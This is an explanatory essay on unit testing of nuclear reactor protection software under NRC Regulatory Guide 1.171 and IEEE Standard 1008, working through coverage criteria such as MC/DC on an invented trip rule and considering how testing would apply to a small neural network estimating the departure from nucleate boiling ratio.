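# Unit testing of software in nuclear safety systems, and how it would change for neural networks

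## Protection systems, their software and neural networks

A reactor protection system detects dangerous conditions in a nuclear power plant and shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator. Engineers call the automatic shutdown signal a trip. Older plants use relays and analogue circuits to determine when to send it, while many newer or modernised plants use software. A defect in that software could leave a reactor running when it should stop, so developers test the program in small pieces, called units, before joining them together. In Regulatory Guide 1.171, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes a way of doing this that its staff accepts.

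That guidance fits programs that people write line by line from a specification. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from numbers that a computer adjusted until the network's outputs matched a set of examples. A network used in a protection system would also need testing, and it is not obvious how much of the accepted method would still apply.

### From sensor to trip

A 1971 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) includes every device and circuit in the protection system, from the sensors to the input terminals of the equipment that acts on the signal. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), a proposed rule, keeps that understanding and treats protection systems as a subset of safety systems. Safety systems include all the equipment a plant relies on to keep the reactor's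 coolant boundary intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit the consequences of an accident. An emergency cooling pump is therefore part of a safety system but not of the protection system, which ends at the signal that starts the pump.

Every plant bases the decision to trip the reactor on more than one sensor. A common arrangement has four channels, each with its own sensors and processor, and each channel determines independently whether conditions require a trip. Voting logic shuts the reactor down if at least two of the four channels signal a trip. A single failed channel therefore cannot cause a needless shutdown or prevent a necessary one.

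A little arithmetic shows how much this buys. Suppose each channel has a probability *p* of failing to respond when the plant needs it, and suppose the channels fail independently. Two-out-of-four voting fails only if three or four channels fail together, which has the probability

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴.

For *p* = 0.01 that comes to about 4 in a million, against 1 in 100 for a single channel.

The sum holds only if the channels stay independent. The NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide that accompanied the proposed rule, calls for signal processing in which the safety function does not depend on the performance of any one channel. Plant staff must also be able to detect that a channel has failed. The NRC's *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023), another draft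 guide, summarises federal design criteria that require a design in which staff can test channels independently while the reactor is running. During such a test, technicians often bypass the channel, which means that they take its vote out of the count.

Software weakens the assumption that the channels fail independently. If all four channels run the same program, they contain the same mistakes, and a condition that defeats one channel will probably defeat the other three at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a shared software defect disables every channel, the system's chance of failing rises from the 4 in a million calculated above to about 1 in 1,000, which is about 250 times higher. Voting does not protect against such a defect, so developers have to keep it out, find it before the software goes into service, or provide some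 other protection that does not share it.

### Units and levels of testing

The software in one channel reads a voltage from a sensor, converts it into a pressure, filters out noise, calculates how fast the pressure is changing, compares the results with limits, and then passes a decision to the voting logic. A unit is the smallest piece of this software that developers test on its own against its own requirements, often a single function or a small group of them.

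An invented example will make the later discussion concrete. No plant uses it, and its numbers are there only for illustration. The unit receives three true-or-false conditions and applies this rule:

trip = not bypassed AND (pressure high OR pressure rising too fast)

Here, "high" means above 16.5 megapascals, and "rising too fast" means rising by more than 0.1 megapascals per second. The three conditions give eight combinations. The rule requires a trip in the three where the channel is not bypassed and the pressure is high, rising too fast, or both. In the other five, the unit must not trigger a trip. A tester can write down the correct output for each combination before the program exists.

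A developer tests the unit by running it apart from the rest of the software, giving it chosen inputs, and comparing its output with what the requirements specify. If the code has AND where the rule has OR, a test with high but steady pressure exposes the mistake, and the fault can only be in a few lines.

Integration testing comes next, when developers join units and test the connections between them. Some mistakes appear only at this stage. For example, the conversion unit might deliver pressure in bar while the comparison unit is written for megapascals. Each unit meets its requirements as its programmer understood them, but the pressure value used in the comparison is wrong by a factor of ten. System testing then runs the complete software on its intended hardware. Testers feed in simulated sensor signals and observe the trip signals that come out, so they can check whether the trip arrives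 soon enough and whether the votes combine correctly.

System tests cannot easily replace unit tests. A filter upstream of a unit may make certain input values almost impossible to produce from the sensor end, so a fault that shows only at those values can stay hidden until a later change to the filter lets them through. When a system test fails, the cause could be anywhere in the system. Unit testing gives a developer direct control over a small piece of logic, so how it would change when that piece is a neural network deserves separate treatment.

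### Which documents bind

Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50) is binding law on reactor licensing. Its most relevant appendices here are Appendix A, which contains the General Design Criteria, and Appendix B, which covers quality assurance. In Appendix A, Criterion 13 requires instruments that cover the ranges plant variables can reach in normal operation, foreseeable disturbances and accidents, and Criterion 21 requires reliable protection systems with testable channels. In Appendix B, Criterion III requires licensees (the companies that hold the licences) to specify quality standards and to verify or check that their designs are adequate. Testing software is one way to check a design.

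Part 50 also makes certain IEEE standards legally binding. Section 50.55a(h) incorporates them by reference, which means that it names an edition of each standard and legally requires compliance with it. The main one is IEEE Standard 603, which sets criteria for the power, instrumentation and control portions of safety systems. Standard 603 cites many other standards, but these are binding only if the regulations incorporate them too. A cited standard that is not incorporated counts as one acceptable method if a regulatory guide has endorsed it. Otherwise, an applicant may use it with a justification.

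Regulatory guides, including Regulatory Guide 1.171, rank below the regulations and the standards that the regulations incorporate. The NRC states in its draft guide of December 2025 that compliance with such guides is not required, and that other methods are acceptable if the applicant gives staff enough information to verify that the methods satisfy the regulations. A developer with a neural network may therefore propose a different way of testing it, but must still do the verification that Appendix B requires. Section 50.55a(z) also allows an applicant to justify an alternative to an incorporated standard.

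### The 2018 edition of IEEE 603

The regulations have long pointed to the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. On December 19, 2025 the NRC proposed to add the 2018 edition. Which edition applies would depend on the age of the plant or of the application:

| Plant or application | Requirement before the change | Requirement under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit issued before January 1, 1971 | The plant's own licensing basis, or IEEE 603-1991 | The same, with IEEE 603-2018 as a further option |
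| Construction permit issued after January 1, 1971 but before May 13, 1999 | IEEE 279 (the older standard) or IEEE 603-1991 | The same, with IEEE 603-2018 as a further option |
| Application filed on or after May 13, 1999 but before the new rule takes effect | IEEE 603-1991 | IEEE 603-1991 or IEEE 603-2018 |
| Application filed after the new rule takes effect | IEEE 603-1991 | IEEE 603-2018 |

Existing plants would thus gain an option without losing any. The most relevant addition for software since the 1991 edition is Clause 5.16, which deals with common-cause failure. The NRC would make only the clause's first sentence binding, which requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat the safety function. It treats the rest as guidance on how to do so. Commission policy already allows several approaches, including arguing from risk or using design measures other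 than diversity. Diversity means backing up one system with a different one that is unlikely to fail in the same way.

It is less clear whether the change has become law. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), a schedule dated February 2, listed October 26, 2026 as the final rule's publication date. By September 1 the date had moved to October 30, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which takes its dates from the NRC's website. Searches of the web and the news on December 4, 2026 found no final rule. The NRC may still have issued one, but the lack of results is a reason to treat the 1991 edition as binding for new applications until a final rule is found.

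Other parts of the framework are also changing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described a 553-page proposal to rewrite reactor licensing, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance lists February 26, 2027 as the expected date for the final rule on licensing, safety oversight and siting. In November 2026 the NRC also asked for comments on draft revisions to its guidance for digital upgrades. The draft removes language that seemed to bar licensees from making digital changes to the reactor protection system, according to *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (Headwaters Wire, 2026), which the outlet labels AI-assisted. Developers of new reactors have another licensing route in Part 53. According to the NRC (2026), the final rule of March 30 adds a risk-informed, performance-based licensing framework open to all reactor technologies.

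### What a small neural network computes

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of simple calculations in which numbers pass from the inputs to the output and never loop back. Its basic element is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and then adds another number, its bias. A common output rule, ReLU (rectified linear unit), then passes the result on if it is positive and replaces it with zero if negative.

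Take a neuron with four inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: pressure 0.5, coolant flow 0.4, inlet temperature 0.2 and heat flux 0.6. Let its weights be 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and −1.2, and its bias 0.1. The sum is

0.40 − 0.20 + 0.06 − 0.72 + 0.10 = −0.36,

so the neuron's output is 0. If the heat flux falls to 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the sum becomes 0.12 and so does the output. A layer consists of many such neurons side by side, all receiving the same inputs but with different weights. Their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. For a network with two hidden layers (layers between the inputs and the output) the whole calculation fits on three lines:

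*h*₁ = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*W*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂)

*y* = *W*₃*h*₂ + *b*₃

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *y* is the output, the *W*s are tables of weights and the *b*s are lists of biases. The term "weights" will include the biases, since training sets both.

Training begins with arbitrary weights and a collection of examples, each of which pairs some inputs with the output that the developer wants. Suppose the wanted output for one example is 1.92 and the untrained network produces 0.40. The squared error is then about 2.31. The training program averages such errors over many examples, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the average error *L*, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

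new weight = old weight − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The factor η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions, the errors on the examples are usually small. The developer then freezes the weights and installs them. The procedure does not guarantee what the network will compute for inputs between the examples or outside their range.

The inference code, which applies the finished weights, is a short program that multiplies, adds, and replaces negative numbers with zero. The same code would work unchanged with weights from a network of the same shape trained to predict house prices. A reviewer of the conventional trip unit can find the line that compares the pressure with 16.5 megapascals, but the inference code has no such line. Usually no single weight makes the comparison either, because every output depends on many weights. To learn how the network responds to low flow, a reviewer has to run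 it or analyse the arithmetic.

### The neural version of the trip function

The neural half of the invented example protects the fuel from overheating. In nucleate boiling, small bubbles form on the surface of a hot fuel rod and then leave it, which carries heat away very well. If the heat flux (the heat that passes through each unit of surface) climbs too high, the bubbles merge into a blanket of steam, cooling deteriorates sharply, and the rod's temperature can jump. The departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR) is the heat flux at which nucleate boiling would break down, divided by the actual heat flux. A ratio of 2 means that the rod is giving off half the critical amount, and a ratio of 1 means that no margin is left.

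No sensor measures this ratio directly, so a protection system has to calculate it from other quantities. In the example, a neural network estimates it from pressure, flow, inlet temperature and heat flux, after training on cases solved by a detailed physics calculation. The channel trips when the estimate falls below a setpoint of 1.3, which is also an invented figure. The network has 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons each, and 1 output. The first hidden layer has 16 × (4 + 1) = 80 weights, the second has 16 × (16 + 1) = 272 and the output has 16 + 1 = 17, for a total of 369. This is very small compared with modern AI networks, which can have billions of weights.

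The example allows a comparison of how the two versions would be tested, but not of how well they protect a reactor, since they guard against different dangers. Common-cause failure is the same problem for the neural network as for conventional software, because four channels with the same 369 weights will make the same estimation errors at the same time whenever their sensors agree.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, whose report number is from 2023, found that any use of AI at nuclear plants focused on applications unrelated to safety. This is the latest evidence at hand on whether any neural network performs a safety function in a power reactor, but it is too old to show whether one does in 2026. The report also noted that the regulatory framework did not explicitly address AI, but that an AI component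 would need a digital platform and would therefore have to meet the existing requirements for instrumentation and control systems.

One of those requirements is only a modest obstacle to neural networks. In its 2023 draft guide, the NRC wants digital safety equipment to be predictable and repeatable, so that a given set of input signals always produces the same output signals. Chatbots can answer the same question in different ways, but the network in the example has fixed weights and no random step, so on the same hardware and software it will always return the same estimate for the same four inputs. The guide's definition of "predictable" also refers to "known relationships" between the states of the system and the responses they require, and a reviewer could fairly object that the network lacks these. Its formula is completely known, but nobody wrote it as a statement of what the channel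 should do.

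## How unit testing is done under Regulatory Guide 1.171

The conventional trip unit has a written rule for what the channel should do, which the network lacks. The NRC's *Software Unit Testing for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (September 1997), the first version of Regulatory Guide 1.171, explained how applicants could test a unit against such a rule. The guide is only a few pages long because most of the method comes from Standard 1008, a unit testing procedure that IEEE (1987) wrote for software of any kind. The NRC endorses the procedure and lists the points on which it wants more.

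The NRC published Revision 1 in July 2013, along with revisions of five related guides on safety software. It had released a draft (NRC, 2012) and addressed public comments before issuing the final version. In its notice of the revision, the NRC (2013) confirmed that it still endorsed the 1987 standard with exceptions. The 1997 guide and the 2012 draft contain most of the same exceptions, so the final version very probably contains them too, although its wording may differ from the draft's. The NRC did not intend to impose the revision on plants that already had operating licences, unless the guide was part of their licensing basis, but it can apply the guide to new applications.

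### Planning the tests

Standard 1008 divides unit testing into eight activities, all of which a developer has to perform. The developer plans the tests in the first three, produces them in the next two, and runs them and assesses the results in the last three. IEEE defines a unit as one or more modules of a single program, together with their control data (such as tables) and the procedures for using them, so a unit can be as small as a single function or as large as a complete program.

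In the planning stage, the developer sets a general approach for all the units in the project. This includes identifying the risks, the sources of test data, who will do the testing, and how much time and equipment they will need. The developer also decides how much testing will be enough. At a minimum, IEEE requires tests to cover every feature in the requirements. If the program is a sequence of instructions, as most programs are, the tests must also execute every instruction that the program can reach. Any gap needs an approved exception.

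The plan also lists the conditions for stopping. Testing ends normally only when it has met the coverage requirements. It can also end abnormally, for example because the tests have exposed a major design fault or time has run out. A developer who writes these conditions down before seeing any results will find it harder to relax them later, when the project is late and the last few tests are difficult. The activity produces a general test plan and, where necessary, requests for resources.

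**Determine the features to be tested.** For each unit, the developer uses the requirements to list the features to test and gives each feature its own identifier. The list for the trip unit would include the trip rule, the three inputs and their permitted values, and any limit on response time. If a unit can be in more than one state, the list must also include every state and every valid change between states. Suppose the requirements also specified that a trip signal must stay on until an operator resets it. The unit would then have a tripped state and an untripped state. Besides trying the eight input combinations from a fresh start, the tester would have to check that the signal stays on after the pressure falls and that a reset clears it.

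IEEE requires testing with invalid inputs as well as valid ones. The rule in the example doesn't specify what the trip unit should do if a sensor has failed and the pressure condition is neither true nor false, so the developer would have to ask whoever wrote the requirements. This activity produces such requests for clarification as well as the list. The requests can be among its most useful products because they expose gaps in the requirements before anyone has run a test. Where complete testing is impractical, the developer chooses what to test based on how people will use the unit, and records the risk in what remains untested.

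**Refine the plan.** The developer fills in the details for the unit, producing a specific plan and schedule. Existing tests might be reusable, or the unit might need a small program that receives its output in place of the voting logic.

### Producing the tests

**Design the set of tests.** The developer divides the test objectives into smaller ones until each can be tested directly with a few test cases. A test case consists of inputs and the result the requirements specify for them. For example, the objective "the channel does not trip while in bypass" needs four cases, one for each combination of the two pressure conditions.

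The developer then examines the unit's design and adds test cases that the requirements alone would not suggest. For example, a filter that stores the last ten pressure readings might go wrong just after start-up, when it has stored only three. The requirements may never mention that the filter stores readings, so only someone who has seen the design would think to test this. The developer can also ask for changes that would make the unit easier to test, such as a way to print its internal values.

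Testers can use the design to choose inputs, but they must take the expected outputs from the requirements. A tester who worked out the expected output by reading a faulty program would write down the faulty output, and the program would pass. This activity produces the test design specification, one of two documents that Standard 1008 requires.

**Implement the plan and design.** The developer obtains or generates the test data, checks that it has the right structure, and collects the program, its tables, its manuals and any other software it needs. The test records list each item's identifier so that a reader can later tell which version the tester ran. For a program made of instructions, the developer must also arrange to record which instructions run during the tests, because the coverage requirements can't be checked without that record.

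### Running the tests and deciding when to stop

**Execute.** The tester runs the tests and marks each as a pass or a failure by comparing the output with the required result. Someone then has to analyse each failure, because the unit is not always to blame. IEEE distinguishes five kinds of fault, each with its own remedy:

| Where the fault lies | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| In the test's specification or data | Corrects it and reruns the tests that failed |
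| In how someone carried out the test | Reruns the procedures that went wrong |
| In the test environment, such as the operating system | Has it corrected and reruns the tests that failed |
| In the unit's code | Has it corrected and reruns all the tests |
| In the unit's design | Has the design and code corrected, changes the tests where necessary, and reruns all of them |

After correcting a fault in the code or the design, the developer must rerun every test, including those the unit has already passed, because a repair can break something that used to work. If a fault in the environment, the code or the design remains uncorrected, the developer must document the reason and prepare to end testing abnormally. The activity produces a log of outcomes, failures and corrections, and the record of which instructions ran.

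**Check for termination.** The developer compares this log with the stopping conditions in the plan. If the tests have missed part of the code or the requirements, the developer writes more tests and runs them. The developer can also add tests because of past failures. For example, if most failures involved the bypass, the developer might test it further even though the existing tests already reach all the code. The developer repeats execution and checking until one of the stopping conditions holds. Each round produces an updated log and any additional tests.

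To evaluate the unit and its testing, the developer records where the testing departed from the plan and where the unit differs from its requirements. If the testing ended abnormally, the developer also identifies the areas that it did not cover well enough. These findings go into the test summary report, the other compulsory document. The developer then stores the tests, data and reports for future use.

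Under Standard 1008, a developer can complete all eight activities and still produce a report that describes a defective unit. The NRC expects more for safety software. Its *Test Documentation for Digital Computer Software Used in Safety Systems* (2013), Regulatory Guide 1.170 and a companion to 1.171, states that planned tests must show positive results. If a test finds an error, the documents must show the correction and the retest.

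### What the NRC adds to the procedure

Some of the NRC's additions concern documentation, which lets an inspector reconstruct the testing years later. The NRC does not require a particular format, but the documents must contain enough information to meet the quality assurance rules in Appendix B. The NRC's 2012 draft calls for the testers' qualifications and duties, any special conditions and equipment, the test procedures with their acceptance limits, and the conditions that must be met before a test begins. It also calls for a description of the items under test, the logs and results, and the acceptance criteria. The records must identify who performed each test, what kind of observation they made, whether the result was acceptable, and what anyone did about a deficiency.

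The NRC made a more substantial addition in 1997, when it limited developers' freedom to choose what to test. Standard 1008 lets them select features according to expected use when they cannot test everything, but the NRC requires the tests to include every feature essential to the safety determination, along with the associated procedures, states, changes of state and characteristics of the data. The 2012 draft has nearly the same list. Expected use would be a poor guide for a trip unit. A reactor might run for decades without its pressure passing the trip limit, so a developer who concentrated on the most common inputs would mostly test cases where the unit should not trip.

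The NRC also wants developers to keep test materials under configuration management, which means that nobody can change them without authorisation and a record of the change. Suppose that a programmer has typed AND where the rule has OR, and that the test with high, steady pressure fails. Someone could make the test pass by correcting the program, or by changing the required output in the test file from "trip" to "no trip". Only a record of changes to the test file would reveal that someone had changed the required output.

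The last addition is independence. Standard 1008 applies even when the person who wrote a unit also tests it, but Appendix B requires someone other than the designer to check a design. The NRC's 1997 guide gave two ways to meet this requirement. Someone who neither designed nor coded the software can choose what the tests must cover, or the developer can choose and someone independent can review the choice. In either case, the independent person needs to know enough about software engineering to do this well.

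The rule makes sense because a programmer who misreads "high or rising too fast" as "high and rising too fast" will write the wrong code and then write tests that expect the wrong answer. In an appendix to the standard, IEEE notes that a developer's self-confidence and detailed knowledge of the design can make it very difficult to choose good tests. It suggests that developers choose the test elements for one another, test one another's code in full, or leave the testing to a separate group. The NRC accepted these arrangements in 1997. Its 2012 draft no longer endorses the appendix, which the NRC found too vague about how to perform specific activities, and refers developers to Regulatory Guide 1.168 for guidance on independence.

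### Why executing every statement is not enough

The NRC's sharpest disagreement with Standard 1008 is over how much of the code the tests should exercise. The standard's minimum is full statement coverage, meaning that every statement in the source code is executed by at least one test, apart from approved exceptions. In 1997 the NRC called this "a very weak criterion" and declined to endorse it as sufficient. The NRC's 2012 draft takes the same position in milder words. Both versions cite Boris Beizer's textbook *Software Testing Techniques* (1990) and *High Integrity Software for Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG/CR-6263, 1995), a report that S. Seth and colleagues wrote for the NRC.

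Neither version of the guide spells out the argument, but the trip unit is enough to supply one. A programmer could write the unit like this:

```
trip = false
if (not bypassed) and (pressure_high or rising_too_fast):
    trip = true
```

A single test can achieve 100 per cent statement coverage. If all three parts of the rule ("not bypassed", "pressure high" and "rising too fast") are true, the program runs the first line, finds that the expression on the second line is true, and runs the third, so it has executed every statement.

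Suppose the programmer typed "and" instead of "or" between the two pressure conditions. Both conditions are true in the same test, so the faulty expression is also true and the unit trips as it should. The developer can report full statement coverage and no failures. In the plant, however, the channel would not trip if the pressure rose slowly past 16.5 megapascals and stayed there.

Branch coverage is stricter. It requires every decision (the whole expression after "if") to come out true at least once and false at least once during testing. The trip unit needs two tests for this. A developer might keep the test above and add one with the same pressure conditions but with the channel in bypass, when the unit must not trip. The faulty program passes this test too, because the bypass blocks the trip whatever the pressure conditions are. It would have failed the first test if that test had used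 high but steady pressure, but branch coverage does not require that choice.

### Four tests for three conditions

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also covers the conditions that make up a decision, such as "pressure high". Under the definition used by NASA, the US space agency, the tests must use every entry and exit point of the program, produce every possible outcome of every decision, and make every condition both true and false at some point. They must also show that each condition can change the decision's outcome independently of the others. To satisfy this last requirement, a developer usually looks for two tests that differ in only one condition and have different correct outputs.

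Four tests are enough for the trip unit:

| Test | In bypass? | Pressure high? | Rising too fast? | Required output | Output with AND in place of OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Trip | No trip (wrong) |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Trip | No trip (wrong) |
| 3 | No | No | No | No trip | No trip |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | No trip | No trip |

Tests 1 and 3 differ only in whether the pressure is high, and that difference determines whether the unit must trip. The same is true of tests 2 and 3 for the rate of rise, and of tests 1 and 4 for the bypass. The faulty program fails two of the four tests.

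High pressure can change the output by itself only when the channel is not in bypass and the pressure is not rising too fast, because otherwise the bypass or the rate of rise already determines the output. Any set of tests that satisfies MC/DC must therefore include one with the bypass off and the pressure high but not rising too fast. The faulty program always fails that test, so any such set detects the fault.

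MC/DC can still miss other errors. Suppose that the programmer used "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the two pressure conditions is true. The program then gives the right answer in all four tests, because none of them has pressure that is both high and rising too fast. That is arguably the most dangerous case of all, and the faulty channel would not trip in it. Oddly enough, the single test for statement coverage would have found this error:

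| Criterion | Tests used | Finds AND in place of OR? | Finds "exclusive or" in place of OR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 1 | No | Yes |
| Branch coverage | 2 | No | Yes |
| MC/DC | 4 | Yes | No |
| All combinations | 8 | Yes | Yes |

For a unit this small, it is sensible to run all eight combinations. But the number of combinations doubles with every added condition, while MC/DC often needs only one more test than the number of conditions. A decision with 20 conditions has 1,048,576 combinations, while MC/DC needs at least 21 tests. The main difficulty in testing every combination is supplying the correct answers, because a million is too many for anyone to write out by hand. Running the tests would take less than 18 minutes on a computer that ran a thousand per second.

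### Faults that code coverage cannot reveal

All of these criteria measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the existing code, so they cannot reveal missing code. Suppose the trip signal has to stay on until an operator resets it, as in the earlier variation, but the programmer forgot this requirement. The unit would still be the three-line program above, and the eight tests would still exercise all of it. Only a test derived from the requirement would show that the signal turns off as soon as the pressure falls. The NRC therefore asks for coverage of both the requirements and the code's structure, and does not accept one in place of the other.

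Tests can also meet the coverage criteria and still miss a wrong number. The unit upstream of the trip rule compares the measured pressure with 16.5 megapascals. If a programmer typed 16.9 by mistake, tests at 16.0 and 17.0 would exercise both outcomes of the comparison and pass. A test at 16.6 would fail. None of the coverage criteria requires that test, but a careful tester would include it because the requirement gives 16.5 as the limit.

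It therefore makes sense to write the tests from the requirements first and measure code coverage afterwards. Boeing's engineers describe MC/DC in this way in a report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, where it helps to assess whether the testing of the requirements was adequate. If such tests leave some code unexecuted, the developer has to find out why. NASA lists four possible explanations:

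- The code does something essential that no requirement mentions.
- A requirement exists, but nobody wrote a test for it.
- The code serves no purpose and nothing in the requirements calls for it.
- The code is there for another configuration of the system, and the current one does not use it.

Each explanation calls for a different response. In the first case someone has to correct the requirements, in the second the developer adds a test, and in the third the code should probably be removed. A developer who invents an input just to reach the unexecuted line will raise the coverage figure without learning which of the four explanations applies, so the figure is most useful when nobody has written tests merely to improve it.

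### Identifying and justifying a criterion

The NRC rejected statement coverage but does not specify another criterion in its place. Both the 1997 guide and the 2012 draft leave it to the applicant to identify and justify the coverage criteria for unit testing. NASA, by contrast, requires 100 per cent MC/DC for every safety-critical software component, and its technical authorities must review and approve any exception.

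NASA's rule gives every project the same target and is easier to enforce, since a reviewer can check a percentage. Under the NRC's approach, two applicants with similar software might propose different criteria, and the outcome depends heavily on how demanding the reviewer is. An applicant also cannot know in advance which justification the reviewer will accept.

The NRC's approach has an advantage for software that makes few decisions. Consider a filter that averages the last ten pressure readings by adding them and dividing by ten. If the programmer writes this as one long sum, the code has no branches or conditions. A single test then achieves full statement coverage, and branch coverage and MC/DC require no further tests. Yet that test might use ten equal readings, which would not reveal whether the program counted one reading twice and left out another. An applicant could truthfully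 claim 100 per cent MC/DC for this filter, but the claim would be very little evidence that the filter works correctly. Under the NRC's guide, a reviewer can reject the claim and ask for a criterion that fits the calculation, such as requiring tests in which each reading in turn differs from the rest.

For the trip unit, a justification could be short. The applicant would propose to run all eight combinations and explain that they cover every case with valid inputs, because the unit keeps no memory of earlier inputs. The applicant would add tests for invalid inputs once someone has decided how the unit should handle them. For a larger unit, the applicant might propose MC/DC together with tests on both sides of every numerical limit, and explain which errors each would catch. The NRC's insistence on a justification matters more than the choice of any one criterion, because it makes the applicant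 think about the errors that the tests could miss.

### The guide's present status

Revision 1 was still current on February 18, 2026, according to the NRC's list of reactor guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. The NRC reviews each guide about every ten years, or sooner if a new issue affects it. It reviewed Regulatory Guide 1.171 in December 2023 and listed the outcome as "Considerations". For Regulatory Guide 1.168, on verification and audits, which it reviewed the same month, the outcome was "Revise". The difference suggests that staff had comments on 1.171 but did not think it needed immediate revision.

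A guide can still be revised after such an outcome. The NRC reached the same conclusion in 2014 about Regulatory Guide 1.163, which covers leak tests of reactor containments. It reviewed that guide again in 2019, found that it needed revision, and published the new version in 2023, nearly nine years after the first review. At a similar pace, the present text of 1.171 would stay in use into the 2030s, but the NRC is now rewriting so much of its framework that it may not follow the older pattern.

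IEEE reaffirmed Standard 1008, which the guide endorses, in 1993 and 2002, but now lists it as superseded. Its likely successor is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an international series on software testing. The NRC endorsed the 1987 edition by name, so the endorsement still stands, and a developer can still follow the eight activities and cite the guide.

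## Deciding what the unit is and testing the code that runs the network

All eight activities in Standard 1008 start from a unit and its requirements. Choosing the unit was easy for the conventional trip function, where one written rule corresponds to three lines of code. In the neural channel, the developer has to decide where one unit ends and the next begins, and that decision determines which tests have a correct answer to compare the output with.

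### The parts of the neural channel

Four parts of the invented example run in the plant. A fifth, the training software, runs only on the developer's computers.

| Part | What it does | What a tester can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Input scaling | Converts four sensor values to numbers between 0 and 1 | The conversion formula |
| Inference code | Applies the weights to the scaled inputs | The network's three-line formula |
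| Weights | Determine the estimate | Nothing for any single weight; an accuracy limit for all 369 together |
| Trip comparison | Signals a trip when the estimate is below 1.3 | The setpoint |
| Training software | Sets the weights | Its own specification as a tool |

Input scaling and the trip comparison are ordinary software. If the scaling converts 10 megapascals to 0 and 18 to 1, it must convert 14 to 0.5. The comparison must trip for an estimate of 1.29, but not for 1.30 or 1.31.

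The scaling constants have to match the ones used in training. Suppose a developer retrains the network on pressures from 9 to 18 megapascals but leaves the plant's scaling constants unchanged. A pressure of 14 megapascals then enters the network as 0.5, although it was scaled to 0.56 in retraining. The scaling code and the network each pass their own tests, but the estimate is wrong. The constants and the weights should therefore share one version number.

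### Weights as data, as code or as part of a unit

Weights could reasonably be treated as data. Standard 1008 already counts control data, such as tables, as part of a unit, and the inference code stays the same when the weights change.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has a category for files that change a program's behaviour without changing its code. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, considered putting a neural network's weights in this category but decided against it because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a simple table but not for a large network that nobody can interpret. The objection is weaker for a network with four inputs and 369 weights.

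Some tools turn weights into code. *A C Code Generator for Fast Inference and Simple Deployment* (2020) describes a program that writes each weight into the source code as a constant. Treating weights as code is useful because retraining would then trigger the full rerun of tests that Standard 1008 requires after a code correction. However, a reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading 369 constants line by line.

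The better choice is to treat the scaling, the inference code and the weights as one unit, with a requirement for its estimate. For example, the requirement might be that the estimate stays within 0.10 of the detailed physics calculation throughout the operating domain, which is the documented range of inputs the network is meant to handle. The developer can also test the inference code separately as a smaller unit, because those tests have exact expected results. Standard 1008's definition of a unit allows both the combined unit and the smaller one.

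### Why a single neuron has no requirement

Individual neurons are not suitable units to test, because training does not give each one a defined job. The neuron in the earlier example had an output of 0.12 for one set of inputs. Doubling its four weights and its bias raises the output to 0.24. If the developer also halves the weights that the next layer applies to that output, every estimate stays the same. A unit test that required 0.12 would therefore fail a network that is just as good as the original.

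Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves every estimate unchanged. Sixteen neurons can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so "the third neuron" has no fixed meaning. Whole layers have the same problem, because a requirement for the estimate does not determine the intermediate values. Dmitriev and colleagues call this a traceability issue and assume that nobody can, in practice, link automatically tuned weights to particular functions of the network.

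### One input that covers all the code

The inference code for a hidden layer might look like this:

```
for each neuron in the layer:
    sum = bias
    for each input:
        sum = sum + weight * input
    if sum < 0:
        sum = 0
    output = sum
```

The output layer uses the same loop without the "if". One test input executes every statement. If that input also makes some sums positive and others negative, it covers both branches. MC/DC then requires nothing more because the decision contains only one condition.

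Such an input is hard to avoid. If the weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all 16 sums in the first hidden layer have the same sign is 2 in 65,536. An untrained network would therefore almost certainly reach 100 per cent on all three criteria with a single test, even though its estimates would have nothing to do with boiling.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of their networks. These inputs exercised every line of the Python code for every network, but neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test drives above a chosen threshold, never exceeded 34 per cent. The finding about code coverage follows from the structure of the program, so it applies to newer networks as well. The experiment does not show that neuron coverage is good at finding faults.

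Code coverage also depends on how the programmer wrote the loop, so the same tests on the same network could produce different percentages. If the loop uses a "maximum of zero and the sum" function instead of an "if", the source code has no branch to cover. If a generator instead writes separate lines for each neuron, the code has 32 "if" statements, and full branch coverage requires inputs that put every hidden neuron on both sides of zero. An applicant can still use code coverage to find lines that never run, such as leftover support for another type of layer, but it cannot show that the weights have been tested adequately.

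### Testing the arithmetic and invalid inputs

Ordinary unit tests work well on the inference code because its formula gives an exact answer for any weights. The tester can therefore choose weights that expose mistakes instead of using the trained ones. For example, the weights in the second hidden layer form a 16-by-16 table, so a program that confuses rows with columns still runs without an error message. A test in which all the weights are equal will pass despite this mistake, but one with 256 different weights will almost certainly fail.

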